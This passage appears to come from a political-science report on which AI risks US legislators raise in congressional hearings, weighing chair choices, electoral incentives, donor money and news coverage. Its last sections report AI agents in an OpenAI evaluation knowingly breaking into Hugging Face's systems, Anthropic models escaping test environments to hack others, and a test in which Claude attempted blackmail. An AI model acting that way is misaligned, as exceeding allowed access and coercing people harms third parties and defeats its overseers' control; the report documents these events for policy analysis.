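Bosley, Esterling and Park (2026), in *From Debate to Statute*, tried to trace the influence of testimony beyond what members say in a hearing and into the text of legislation. They studied a 2017 House bill on nuclear waste, not AI. They compared the version introduced in June with the one a committee reported in November, and looked for links to a September hearing.

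A program found 11 differences between the two texts. The language model GPT-4.1-mini grouped them into nine policy changes and identified which of the hearing's 112 speeches were relevant to each. It then scored each match from 0 to 3 on how early the speaker raised the idea, how much the speech added and how closely the bill resembled it.

Of the 1,008 possible pairs of a speech and a change to the bill, 96 were relevant, and 14 of those scored at least 2 on all three scales. All 96 concerned technical changes, such as when the government could store its waste at a temporary site. The most common link between testimony and the bill, found in 45 of 82 cases, was that a speaker had described the problem in a way the bill later reflected. The bill used a speaker's wording only once.

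Bosley and colleagues conclude that the committee was learning and deliberating, and find no support for position-taking, meaning making statements because voters will like them. But none of the nine changes concerned the political questions, such as money for particular states, where position-taking would be most likely. Also, the scores measure resemblance, and a witness can resemble a bill's drafters because both talked to the same lobbyist or read the same report.

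The paper also gets some details wrong. It attributes the hearing to two different House subcommittees, which matters because witnesses before a panel that wasn't revising the bill would have had less chance to influence it. The most influential speaker on one change, a Ms. Tubb, works for the Heritage Foundation in one table and for an electric utility in another. The paper describes four of the seven speakers it names as having measurable influence as members of Congress, although the method was meant to measure outside witnesses. The researchers have not yet compared the model's scores with those of human coders, and they present the case as a demonstration of the method.

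The result fits what happened in the Judiciary subcommittee, where Blumenthal took the idea of countermeasures from a witness and put it into his own words. Applying the method to AI would require versions of a bill from before and after a hearing. Hearings held only to learn about AI or question a company don't involve such a bill.

### Chairs choose the panel

Chairs tend to invite witnesses who will talk about what the chair already wants to discuss, so a change of panel may result from a chair's interests rather than cause them. Blumenthal was interested in loss of control before he presided over the July 2023 hearing, which had three witnesses who could discuss it. He had brought up superhuman and self-improving machines in May, and he had talked with Amodei before the hearing. In his opening statement, before any witness had spoken, he called for research on "out of control scenarios".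 The news site Axios (2023) previewed the hearing under the heading "Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach" and introduced Amodei's company as one known for being slow and careful.

The same problem affects hearings where nobody mentioned the risk. Mowshowitz heard almost nothing about catastrophic risk at the Senate Commerce hearing of May 2025, where the witnesses were Altman and executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave. All four urged a hands-off approach, according to Hendrix's site, Tech Policy Press, although Altman had embraced calls for regulation two years earlier. The panel gave senators little reason to raise such risks, but a chair who wanted to hear about them could have invited Bengio.

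The chair's questions and the choice of witnesses may have the same origin, so it is fairer to test the witnesses' influence on members who did not run the hearing. By that test, the July 2023 panel had little effect on which risks members raised. Klobuchar and Blackburn asked about much the same things as in May, and the only senator who turned to loss of control was the chair. The best evidence for the witnesses' influence is Blackburn's question about AI agents in September 2024. She had not asked about AI that acts on its own at either of the 2023 hearings, and the witness she asked had colleagues who were about to publish on the subject.

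## Electoral incentives: questions about elections and children

Chairs choose the subject of a hearing and most of its witnesses, but each member decides how to use their own five or seven minutes. Members who want to be reelected have a reason to spend that time on something voters care about. If this explains their questions, members should ask most about risks that already worry their constituents, and ask more often as their own elections approach.

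### Positions, credit and votes

The classic version of this argument comes from the political scientist David Mayhew, in *Congress* (1974). He assumed that members of Congress want above all to win re-election, and sorted what they do to win it into three activities. Advertising spreads the member's name with little or no message about issues. Credit claiming persuades people that the member personally got the government to do something they wanted, such as building a dam. Position-taking means making a public statement because voters will like it.

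A member of Congress can take a position without achieving results, and is then, in Mayhew's words, "a speaker rather than a doer." Highton and Rocca (2005), in *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena*, quote a later remark by Mayhew that politicians "often get rewarded for taking positions rather than achieving effects." Members have trouble claiming credit for a large national law because voters doubt that one of 535 members was responsible for it. On a subject like AI, a statement in a hearing may help a member with voters more than months of work on a bill.

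Mayhew also noticed that members speak most boldly when their voters agree with each other. When voters are divided or unsure, members hedge, and an office may keep two form letters on the same controversy, one for each side. Hardly anybody favors chatbots that harm children or fake recordings that trick voters. Strict rules for AI companies are a riskier subject, since some voters work in the industry and others want it to beat China.

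Mayhew thought most members do best to keep their old positions and adopt new ones cautiously. Members in danger of losing may gamble on a new subject. Warren Magnuson, a Washington Democrat, took up consumer protection after a surprisingly narrow win in 1962. Joseph McCarthy, a Wisconsin Republican who feared defeat in 1952, chose Communism as his issue after asking for suggestions at a dinner in 1950. Other politicians watch how such candidates fare and copy what works.

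### Measuring grandstanding

Mayhew relied largely on cases and anecdotes. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), Ju Yeon Park measured how House members use their time in hearings. Park counted a statement as grandstanding if it praised or denounced somebody, took a position on a policy, or asked a question meant to embarrass the witness. Neutral descriptions and questions that sought facts or expert opinion were at the other end of the scale.

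Park took 3,000 paragraphs from members' statements and hired 169 of the 387 online workers who took a qualifying test. The workers compared two paragraphs at a time and picked the one that sounded more like grandstanding. Each paragraph went through 20 comparisons, 30,000 in all, and a statistical model scored it based on how often it was picked and which paragraphs it was compared with. Park then trained other models to predict the scores from the wording of 2,700 paragraphs, and used them to rate about a million statements from 12,820 hearings held between 1997 and 2016 on a scale from 0 to 100.

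On the 300 paragraphs that Park set aside, the predictions correlated with the workers' scores at 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match. The predictions are therefore rough for a single statement but more useful when averaged over a member's statements in a two-year Congress.

Members grandstanded more when they had less power to make laws. The same member scored about 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority when the two parties shared control of the government, and 1.3 points higher when one party controlled all of it. For comparison, a member's average typically varied by 4.3 points from Congress to Congress. Members also scored about 2.5 points higher in powerful committees such as Ways and Means, where leaders propose most of the bills, than in their other committees. They scored 2 points higher in committees on foreign affairs and national security, where the president dominates.

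AI fits this pattern because members have held many hearings on it and passed few laws. LSE's *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (2024), an article based on a later study, predicts that grandstanding will continue unless hearings focus on specific proposals.

*Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (Park, 2023) compares members' grandstanding scores with their election results. When a member's average score rose by one point, their vote share in the next election was about 0.07 percentage points higher. Between terms, 72 percent of score changes were no larger than 4.3 points, so the usual gain would be at most 0.3 percentage points. Park also reports that members whose scores jumped by more than 10 points gained 6.6 percent in vote share on average. In the model, a jump of that size accounts for only about 0.7 percentage points, so most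 of the gain must have had other causes.

Park tested whether members grandstand because they have just won easily, and found no link between the grandstanding score and the previous election's result. The electoral reward for grandstanding appeared in hearings where many members spoke, and the effect was negative in the least busy hearings. Park describes the findings as correlational, because something else that changed over time could have raised both the score and the vote.

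Few voters watch hearings, so members need other ways to reach them. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), a working paper from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, found that people believe credit claiming and respond well to it, but little of it reaches them. Press releases are one way to reach voters, and they show which part of a hearing an office thinks will please them. In May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked Altman's panel about elections, privacy, a pause in AI development and the right to sue. The headline of his office's press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023), mentioned elections and company liability.

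Park's score can't show why members prefer one risk to another, because it measures the style of a statement, not its subject. A member who denounces a company for harming children could score the same as one who denounces it for building machines that nobody can stop. The scores also end in 2016. *Scientists in Congress*, by Ban, Park and You, later applied the measure to how legislators question academics and think tank researchers, but its transcripts end in 2018. The best available evidence for AI hearings is still the record of which members asked which questions.

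### Election deepfakes threaten the members themselves

Members of Congress are likely targets of election deepfakes, so a member might ask about them for self-protection, even if no voter ever heard the question. This motive is also electoral, but it differs from position-taking because the member wants a real remedy.

Amy Klobuchar pursued the subject more persistently than anyone else in the hearings examined here. On 12 September 2023 she, Hawley, the Maine Republican Susan Collins and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons introduced a bill against fraudulent AI-generated campaign content, according to News From The States' *Congress starts trying to figure out how to set AI*. The same day, she raised campaign deepfakes in a Senate Commerce subcommittee. Two weeks later, as chair of the Rules Committee, she led a hearing on AI and elections, which Hendrix's site transcribed. She also asked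 about elections in the Judiciary subcommittee in May and July 2023. She raised the same risk in three committees, as one would expect if a member's own priorities mattered more than the committee's jurisdiction.

The Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on election deepfakes on 16 April 2024, seven months before the presidential election. Blumenthal opened by playing a robocall that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told New Hampshire residents not to vote in the January primary. He said no candidate or voter was safe from deepfakes. The witnesses were New Hampshire's secretary of state, David Scanlan, and the heads of three companies that clone voices or detect fakes.

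Several remarks came from campaign experience. Klobuchar described a doctored photograph, made without AI, that spread the day after two Minnesota police officers died. Somebody had taken a picture of her at an old rally, circled her in red, and put "Defund the Police" signs in people's hands. Blumenthal recalled an older fear of anonymous flyers left on cars outside churches on the Sunday before an election.

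The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025), shows that five senators asked questions.

| Senator | Risk categories | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut), chair | Elections and deepfakes | Licenses and safety tests for AI models |
| Josh Hawley (R-Missouri), ranking member | Children; elections and deepfakes | None |
| Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) | Elections and deepfakes | None |
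| Mazie Hirono (D-Hawaii) | Elections and deepfakes | None |
| Sheldon Whitehouse (D-Rhode Island) | Elections and deepfakes | None |

No legislator asked about loss of control. Blumenthal asked about false Chinese claims, spread with the help of AI-generated images, that an American weapon had caused wildfires in Hawaii. This report counts his question under deepfakes because it was not about China overtaking the United States in AI.

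Senator Josh Hawley is in the elections category only because the category covers all AI content that imitates real people. He asked about boys at a New Jersey high school who had used AI to make sexual images of girls in their class, and about how to help the victims, but not about voting. Ben Colman, a witness, said that 98 percent of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99 percent of the people they targeted were women. The press release from Hawley's office that day, *Hawley Urges Senate Leadership to Protect Americans and U.S. Elections* (2024), nonetheless put elections in its headline.

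Whitehouse's question was the least theatrical. He asked where criminal law had gaps and whether New Hampshire's attorney general could report back after prosecuting the people behind the robocall. By Park's definition this was information-seeking, so if Whitehouse had an electoral motive, it did not lead him to make a speech.

Blumenthal and two witnesses contrasted deepfakes with more speculative dangers. Blumenthal said the threat was "not science fiction", and Colman said he was not engaging in "doomerism". Rijul Gupta, who runs a detection company, told senators that AI was much more likely to produce a society like *1984* than one like *The Terminator*. In this hearing, at least, the discussion of a present harm included an argument against worrying about machines out of control.

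The evidence of harm was weaker than the hearing's tone suggested. Scanlan said the 5,000 to 25,000 calls had not visibly affected the primary, which had record turnout. He called the recording primitive and said a human impressionist could have made it. Blumenthal replied that nobody could know how many people would have voted without the calls. That is true, but senators do not usually hold hearings on scams with no detectable effect. Self-protection helps explain why they took this one so seriously.

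At the Rules Committee's hearing in September 2023, senators agreed that some action was needed but split mostly along party lines over the government's role in regulating political content, according to FedScoop's *Senate lawmakers see a need to legislate against deepfakes threatening elections*. TechTarget's *Lawmakers concerned about deepfake AI's election impact* reported that no deepfake bill had reached the floor of either chamber by the following April. Gupta cited a University of Maryland survey at the April hearing in which, he believed, 89 percent of voters supported federal regulation. Hawley urged the leaders of both parties to schedule a vote.

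### Children and chatbots

Harm to children doesn't threaten a member's own campaign, but any member can oppose it and almost nobody will attack them for doing so. At the July 2023 hearing with Amodei, Bengio and Russell, Hawley listed his priorities for AI legislation as "workers, kids, consumers, and national security." Loss of control was not on the list, although all three witnesses had warned about it. Workers, parents and consumers are voters, and national security is a familiar campaign subject.

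Hawley's questions that day covered only part of the list, and none were about children. Two years later he was chairman of the crime subcommittee and could choose the subject of its hearings. On 16 September 2025 he held one on chatbots, which Hendrix's site called the first major hearing on their safety.

Three parents testified at the Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 hearing *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son and Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots. A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said that a Character.AI chatbot had turned her son against his family and encouraged him to harm himself. He was living in a treatment center at the time of the hearing. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said that three in four teenagers used AI companions, but only 37 percent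 of parents knew their children used AI.

Dick Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that protecting children online was "one of the few issues that unites a very diverse caucus." He added that when he chaired the Judiciary Committee, its most conservative and most liberal members had all voted to deal with the threat. In Mayhew's account, this kind of agreement makes bold statements safe.

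Hawley's first questions also fit the account. He asked Jane Doe to confirm that she had limited her son's screen time and that the family went to church together. He also asked whether this changed after the boy began talking to the chatbot. She said her son stopped going to church and mocked the idea that God existed. Hawley said the chatbot had tried to undermine her role as a parent and the family's beliefs.

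Senator Josh Hawley seemed to know most of the answers already, so the exchange served more to show the public what had happened than to inform him. Parental authority and faith are also themes that appeal to many conservative voters in Missouri. The next day, his office's *ICYMI* (2025) publicized the hearing under the words "Every Parent's Worst Nightmare". Hawley's concern may still have been sincere. He told Jane Doe that he had three children, aged 4, 10 and 12.

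Durbin's position is harder to explain by electoral motives. He had announced in April 2025 that he would not run again, yet he used the hearing to promote the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies in federal court over harm from their products. He compared the effort to his long fight against tobacco companies that sold to children and mentioned his past as a trial lawyer.

On 18 November 2025 a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held its own hearing on chatbots, announced as covering their benefits as well as their risks. The witnesses were two psychiatrists and a privacy researcher. If members had wanted only an emotional clip for their campaigns, they would probably have invited the families again.

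### Victims, proof and a remedy

A simpler explanation for the attention to children is that the problem was ready for Congress to work on. The parents could name the victims and the companies, and they had records. Raine said that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times in conversations with his son, six times as often as the boy had. The families had already gone to court, where they met obstacles that a law could remove. Character.AI argued that a contract the Texas boy had supposedly accepted at 15 limited its liability to $100. Garcia said the company had called her son's last messages confidential trade secrets.

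Even a legislator with no interest in re-election could sensibly begin with cases that have a victim to testify, a company to sue, and some agreement about what a law should require. Loss of control offered none of these in 2025. At the China committee's hearing that June, members discussed a laboratory test in which an AI let an imaginary person die.

The Take It Down Act also supports this reading. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April 2025. The act addressed a clear harm that victims could describe, and platforms could carry out the remedy. But opposing it would also have been politically dangerous for members seeking reelection, so the vote count alone doesn't show whether they supported it on its merits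 or out of electoral caution.

Election deepfakes, like intimate images, involved a known incident, a suspect and a draft bill, and members also had a personal stake in the outcome. The election bill stalled while the intimate-images bill passed, probably because rules on campaign speech divided the parties. A concrete harm seems to have been enough to get members to ask questions, but passing a law also required agreement on the remedy.

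Hawley's later conduct supports the same conclusion. Once the Hugging Face break-in had produced a victim and a defendant, loss of control was a risk he could address with the remedy he already favored, making companies liable in court.

### Did members facing an election ask more?

No published study appears to have compared members' questions about AI with the dates of their elections. A small comparison is possible in the Senate, where only about a third of seats are up for election every two years.

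Of the 13 senators who asked questions at the May 2023 hearing, Hawley, Klobuchar, Hirono and Blackburn were up for re-election in November 2024. All four asked about elections and deepfakes. Of the nine others, only Coons did. If the five who asked about these topics had been chosen at random from the 13, the chance of including all four up for re-election would have been 9 in 1,287, or less than 1 percent.

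This is the strongest evidence for the electoral explanation in any of the tallies, but it rests on very few people. Blackburn's question was about artists' voices and likenesses, not campaigns. Without it, three of the four senators facing an election asked about elections, compared with one of the nine others, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 5 percent of the time. Klobuchar also had another reason to be interested, since her Rules Committee handles election law. The pattern could also be a product of the search itself, because looking through a small table for patterns will eventually turn one up.

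The April 2024 hearing fits the same pattern. Four of the subcommittee's 11 members were running that year, and three of them asked questions. Of the seven who were not running, only Blumenthal, the chair, did. Alex Padilla, who had run California's elections as secretary of state, attended but asked nothing. Whitehouse, who was not on the subcommittee but was also up for re-election, asked questions too. Four of the five questioners were seven months from facing voters.

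The July 2023 hearing doesn't fit the electoral incentives explanation. Klobuchar, who was running in 2024, asked about elections, but Hawley and Blackburn, who were also running, did not. Blumenthal asked about elections too, although his term ran until January 2029.

Questions about children show no sign of such a pattern either. Seven senators attended the chatbot hearing of September 2025, and none was seeking re-election to the Senate in 2026. Durbin was retiring, Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee, and the other five had terms lasting until 2029 or 2031. Four members of the subcommittee, Lindsey Graham, John Cornyn, Chris Coons and Cory Booker, were seeking re-election in 2026, but the official record does not list any of them as present.

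The contrast suggests that a coming campaign gives senators a reason to worry about deepfakes, which may fade after election day, while harm to children is a politically safe subject in any year. But a hearing's date and competing business also affect attendance, so two hearings can't establish that the motives differ in this way.

These senators also don't show whether close races matter, because all five who were running in 2024 (the four from May 2023 and Whitehouse) won by more than ten points. Mayhew expected members in danger of losing to try out new subjects, which implies that members in close races would take up AI early. Justin Grimmer of Stanford University found that members from districts with many of the other party's voters tend to emphasize government spending, whereas members from friendly districts build their public image around the positions they take. His finding implies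 that members in close races would talk about spending instead.

In May 2023, only Senator Jon Ossoff asked about AI and children. He had won his last election in Georgia by little more than one point, the narrowest margin among the 13 senators, but one case is too few to test either theory.

Election years may matter less than the individual cases suggest. No title in the list of hearings that ends in May 2026 mentions elections, even though every House seat and a third of the Senate's were on the ballot that November. If an approaching election were enough to prompt such hearings, committees should have returned to deepfakes by then. But members may have asked about elections in hearings whose titles don't mention them, and Republicans had taken control of the Senate in 2025, including the committees that Blumenthal and Klobuchar had led.

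A proper test would follow the same senators for several years. It would compare the share of each senator's risk questions that concerned elections, and the share that concerned children, in the two years before the senator's election with the shares in the other four years of the term. Only hearings about AI in general should count, because nearly everyone at a hearing about deepfakes asks about deepfakes. The people who code the questions should not know who asked them or when.

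House members all face voters every two years, so the useful comparison among them is between close and safe districts. Retiring members would make a third group. If members ask about popular subjects mainly to win votes, they should ask about them less after announcing their retirement. If they ask as much as before, as Durbin appears to have done, conviction or habit is the better explanation.

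### Voters were already afraid

If members had followed only their voters' fears, they would have asked about loss of control much earlier. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended the day before Altman testified in May 2023 found that 61 percent of Americans thought AI could threaten civilization, but none of the 13 senators at the hearing asked about losing control of AI.

In his opening statement in July, Blumenthal said the word he had kept hearing from people since the earlier hearing was "scary", and that they were gripped by the "science-fiction image" of a device out of control. He was the only senator at the July hearing to ask about that risk. This fits the electoral explanation, even though the other three questioners presumably had frightened constituents too.

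The fear was still widespread in autumn 2026. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive answers in every one. In one of them, a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

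These figures do not show that loss of control would win many votes. The 73 percent includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned about human survival, and they may choose a candidate for other reasons. The question also doesn't specify how AI would threaten survival, so some respondents may have been thinking of misuse, such as terrorists with biological weapons. People may say that AI is moving too fast because they fear for their jobs. The autumn polls came after the Hugging Face incident, so they can't show what voters feared when members were asking other questions in 2025.

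Members might lag behind even clear polls because, as Mayhew wrote in a note, a cautious politician waits to see how an issue fares in a campaign before relying on it. He called polling evidence suggestive but never conclusive. Through 2025 nobody had won or lost a seat in Congress over rogue AI, whereas health care and taxes had decided many races, and members knew from experience how voters reacted to them.

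Members also need a remedy to propose when they raise a risk. They could call for a ban on deepfakes and for a right for parents to sue over chatbots. The proposed remedies for loss of control included licenses and a pause in development, both of which might slow American companies. A member who proposed them could expect the reply that China would win, and voters were less united on that question than on children's safety.

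Fear of embarrassment may also have discouraged questions about loss of control. Legislators often raised the subject by mentioning films, and Gupta used *The Terminator* to make the worry sound misplaced. A member who asks how to stop a machine uprising risks ridicule, unlike one who comforts a grieving parent. By June 2025, when Dunn asked about Claude's attempt at blackmail, he could point to a published experiment.

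These reasons are plausible, but they make the electoral explanation hard to disprove, because it can treat questions about a risk as following voters and silence as caution about them. The explanation gains support only where it predicts who will ask and when, as it seems to for election deepfakes in 2023 and 2024. It is less useful for explaining why members asked about one frightening risk and not another.

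### Money from AI companies

Campaign money can discourage members from taking up the AI risks the public fears. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The group opposes strict state laws on AI. In November it named its first target, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored a bill to make the largest AI developers publish safety plans. Because the bill was aimed at catastrophic harm, politicians considering campaigning on loss of control had reason to worry that the group would target them too.

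By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want safeguards on AI.

No study has linked these sums to what members ask in hearings. Park examined the effect of speeches on donations from ordinary PACs, which collect money and give limited amounts to candidates. Grandstanding made no measurable difference to these contributions, but more effective lawmakers received more. The model estimates a gap of about $590,000 per two-year term between the least and the most effective members. Donors apparently cared more about legislative results than about speeches.

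If AI companies behave like those donors, a senator can denounce them on camera with little risk of losing contributions, as long as no bill follows. Hawley's attacks on Meta and OpenAI would then carry little risk, and so would a question about loss of control. But Park's figures cover direct contributions from 1997 to 2016, and a super PAC can also punish a member by paying for an opponent's advertisements. Even so, a question provokes companies much less than a law does. Industry money is therefore more likely to explain why Congress has not passed AI bills than why it has been silent about rogue AI.

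## News coverage and incidents: when loss of control entered the questions

Committee jurisdiction changes over decades, and fear of AI was already widespread among voters in May 2023, so neither easily explains why a risk that no senator asked about at Altman's first hearing had its own hearing in September 2026. News coverage can change in a day. If members follow it, they should ask more about a risk as its media salience (the amount of coverage it gets) rises, and stop asking when reporters stop covering it.

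### Who leads whom

Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for the process by which some subjects win the attention of the public or of politicians while others go unnoticed. To study it, they measure how much several groups talk about a subject over time and check whose changes come first. The usual tool is vector autoregression, which predicts each group's attention from the recent past of every group, including its own. With only two groups and one past week, the prediction for Congress is:

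Congress this week = a + b × Congress last week + c × news last week + an unexplained remainder

The middle term is there because members who talked about AI last week will probably talk about it again. If c is reliably above zero, last week's coverage helps predict how often members talk about AI, even after accounting for their own earlier remarks. With c at 0.02, 100 extra articles in one week would predict two extra statements by members the next week. A second equation swaps the roles to check whether members' statements predict later coverage.

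News coverage that came before legislators' questions did not necessarily prompt them. Axios previewed the July 2023 hearing with Amodei, Bengio and Russell, so its coverage came before the questions, but the hearing had prompted the coverage. A separate event can also prompt both. When a company discloses an accident, reporters write about it within hours, but a committee may take weeks to schedule a session, so the articles would come first even if members were reacting to the accident itself.

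Barberá and colleagues (2019) compared tweets by members of Congress and by the public on 100 policy topics. According to Schiff's (2024) summary in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, the general public did not lead Congress's priorities, although members were more responsive to their own supporters.

Schiff then applied similar methods to AI. The study covers 2017 to 2019 and uses about 4.9 million public tweets, 1,477 tweets from members of Congress and 5,773 articles in the *New York Times*. Schiff measured how often each group used three "frames", or ways of presenting AI. The innovation frame is about economic growth, the competition frame is mostly about losing to China, and the ethics frame covers bias, human rights and safety. The percentages below are calculated from Schiff's counts.

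| Source | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 5% | 19% | 4% |
| Congress's tweets | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| *New York Times* articles | 68% | 90% | 69% |

A newspaper article has room for all three frames and a tweet rarely does, so the last row isn't comparable with the others. But members' tweets mentioned ethics far more often than the public's did.

When the public tweeted more about AI, members of Congress tweeted more about it afterward. No other link between the public, the newspaper and Congress was as strong. The pattern held for AI in general and for the innovation frame but not for ethics, so members' interest in ethical questions must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from experts or advocacy groups. Schiff warns that the method gives only limited evidence about causes. The data from Congress are also thin, at fewer than one and a half tweets a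 day from 535 members.

Neither study measured hearings, and the method would be hard to apply to them. Members can tweet at any hour but can question witnesses only when a committee meets. Most weeks would have no AI hearing, and a researcher couldn't tell from those weeks how worried members were. Schiff's frames also don't include loss of control, though according to a note in the paper, an "AI safety" frame has grown since. For hearings, it is more practical to compare what members asked before and after a single event, but this proves less.

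### Which harms the news covers

Knowing which AI risks the news covers helps in judging whether members follow it. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The language model GPT-4o picked out the articles that described an effect of AI, summarized the harms and sorted them into the seven domains of MIT's risk repository.

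News coverage most often discussed socioeconomic and environmental harms. Risks from the way people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much, got much less attention. Among American outlets, right-leaning ones wrote most about malicious actors and misuse, while left-leaning ones wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harms.

The first finding resembles members' questions, since those about jobs and copyright belong in the socioeconomic domain. The partisan finding resembles them less. Competition with China, the favorite subject of Republicans in the 2023 hearings and afterward, fits best in the domain that left-leaning outlets emphasized. Either Republican members were not simply repeating the outlets on their own side, or the domains are too broad to show that they were.

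These domains are certainly too broad to show how much the press wrote about loss of control, which is grouped with ordinary software failures. Allaham and colleagues could download only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls, so the sample probably underrepresents some newspapers that congressional staff read. It also ends almost two years before the Hugging Face incident.

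### A robocall at a hearing about office software

In January 2024, around the time of the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire, AI-made sexual images of Taylor Swift spread online. Days later, the House Administration Committee held a hearing on how Congress uses AI.

The witnesses, who came from legislative branch support agencies including the Library of Congress and the Government Publishing Office, talked about proofreading, drafting memos and checking the quality of passports. But the chairman, Bryan Steil, and the ranking member, Joseph Morelle, both brought up the robocall, and Morelle also mentioned the Swift images, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers wrestle with congressional use of AI amid rising risk of deepfakes*. Morelle connected these incidents to the hearing's subject by saying that "threats and risks exist here in the legislative branch, too."

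This is a very clear case of news entering a hearing, but the news supplied examples more than it changed anyone's concerns. Morelle had recently reintroduced a bill to make distributing deepfake pornography a federal crime, so the idea predated the Swift images. The two members may also have made these points in their own remarks. Roll Call does not report them as questions to witnesses, so they would not necessarily count in a member tally.

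The news had even less effect on what the committees chose to discuss. Three other panels held AI hearings within about a week of the robocall, on cultural institutions, criminal investigations and veterans' data. They had probably chosen those subjects before it happened, since House chairs normally give a week's notice. The Senate Judiciary subcommittee's hearing on election deepfakes, which was about the robocall itself, was not held until April. Members can therefore mention an event within days, but a hearing devoted to it may take about three months.

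### Fear before the incident

Starting in July makes it easy to exaggerate the change in 2026. On 16 April, three months before the Hugging Face incident, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". According to the account posted by the Office of Rep. Min, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction" as it raced ahead.

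Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told members, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he wanted serious government funding for AI safety research. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was hopeful about using AI to cure diseases but doubted that Congress would act in time. He imagined finding in ten years that "the house is on fire."

Members were uneasy partly because Anthropic had recently announced that its Mythos model was so good at getting past cybersecurity that only selected customers could use it. Many openly worried about this, before any agent had escaped.

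Members' fears in April were still vague. Crane did not say whether destruction would come from enemies with AI weapons, from an accident or from machines that nobody could stop, so coders would probably disagree about which risk category applies. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, instead raised AI's energy consumption and its use in the war with Iran. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared an AI-run factory to *Star Trek* and asked what congressional districts could do to attract AI companies.

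Loss of control had also come up in formal hearings, including the China committee's in June 2025, but it was not the announced subject of any hearing on the list that ends in May 2026.

### From the disclosure to the letters

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face. According to Liu, Chris Painter of the testing organization METR later told senators that the company had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and that roughly 700 of them took part in the break-in. Another witness, the former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo (2026), said in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that the agents knew the break-in was outside their assigned tasks and did it anyway.

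House members reacted first. Soon after the disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's office, the bill would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. At the China committee's hearing a year earlier, Moran had asked about staying ahead of China.

On 3 August the leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI. A week later 19 House Democrats (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson, asking him to schedule open hearings immediately, with the heads of the largest AI companies under oath. They pointed out that Anthropic had disclosed three cases of its own in which models left a test environment and hacked someone else, and that the company had failed to notice for months. They called the incidents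 a possible "canary in the coal mine".

The signers included Ansari, who had talked about war and energy in April, and Ro Khanna of California, who had asked the China committee's witnesses about jobs. Signing a colleague's letter is a weaker sign of interest than asking a question. The letter also included an older worry, that AI threatened to displace millions of workers.

Senators questioned OpenAI in September, after more news coverage. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting* (2026), released by Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office on 9 September, presents the senator's letter as a response to new press accounts of what the agents had done. In a letter posted on the website Capitol Releases (2026), evidently the same one, Blumenthal asks about a *Time* report in which an OpenAI employee said related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. Sen.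 Josh Hawley's letter has the same date and cites "new, disturbing evidence", according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack By Rogue* (2026). LaCasse reported that Hawley asked Altman 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October. Sen. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models.

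That same week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic, saying the companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. The Associated Press report on ABC News's site suggests that lawmakers were responding to Coxon as well as to the break-in. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* attributes the timing of Hawley's investigation to the backlash that Coxon's warnings set off.

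The resignation may have had its largest effect on the Senate Commerce Committee. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. LaCasse reported that people who knew about the talks had told the news site Semafor that Coxon's departure was largely the motive. Klobuchar had asked mainly about elections in 2023, and the framework Cruz presented in September 2025 had left out loss of control.

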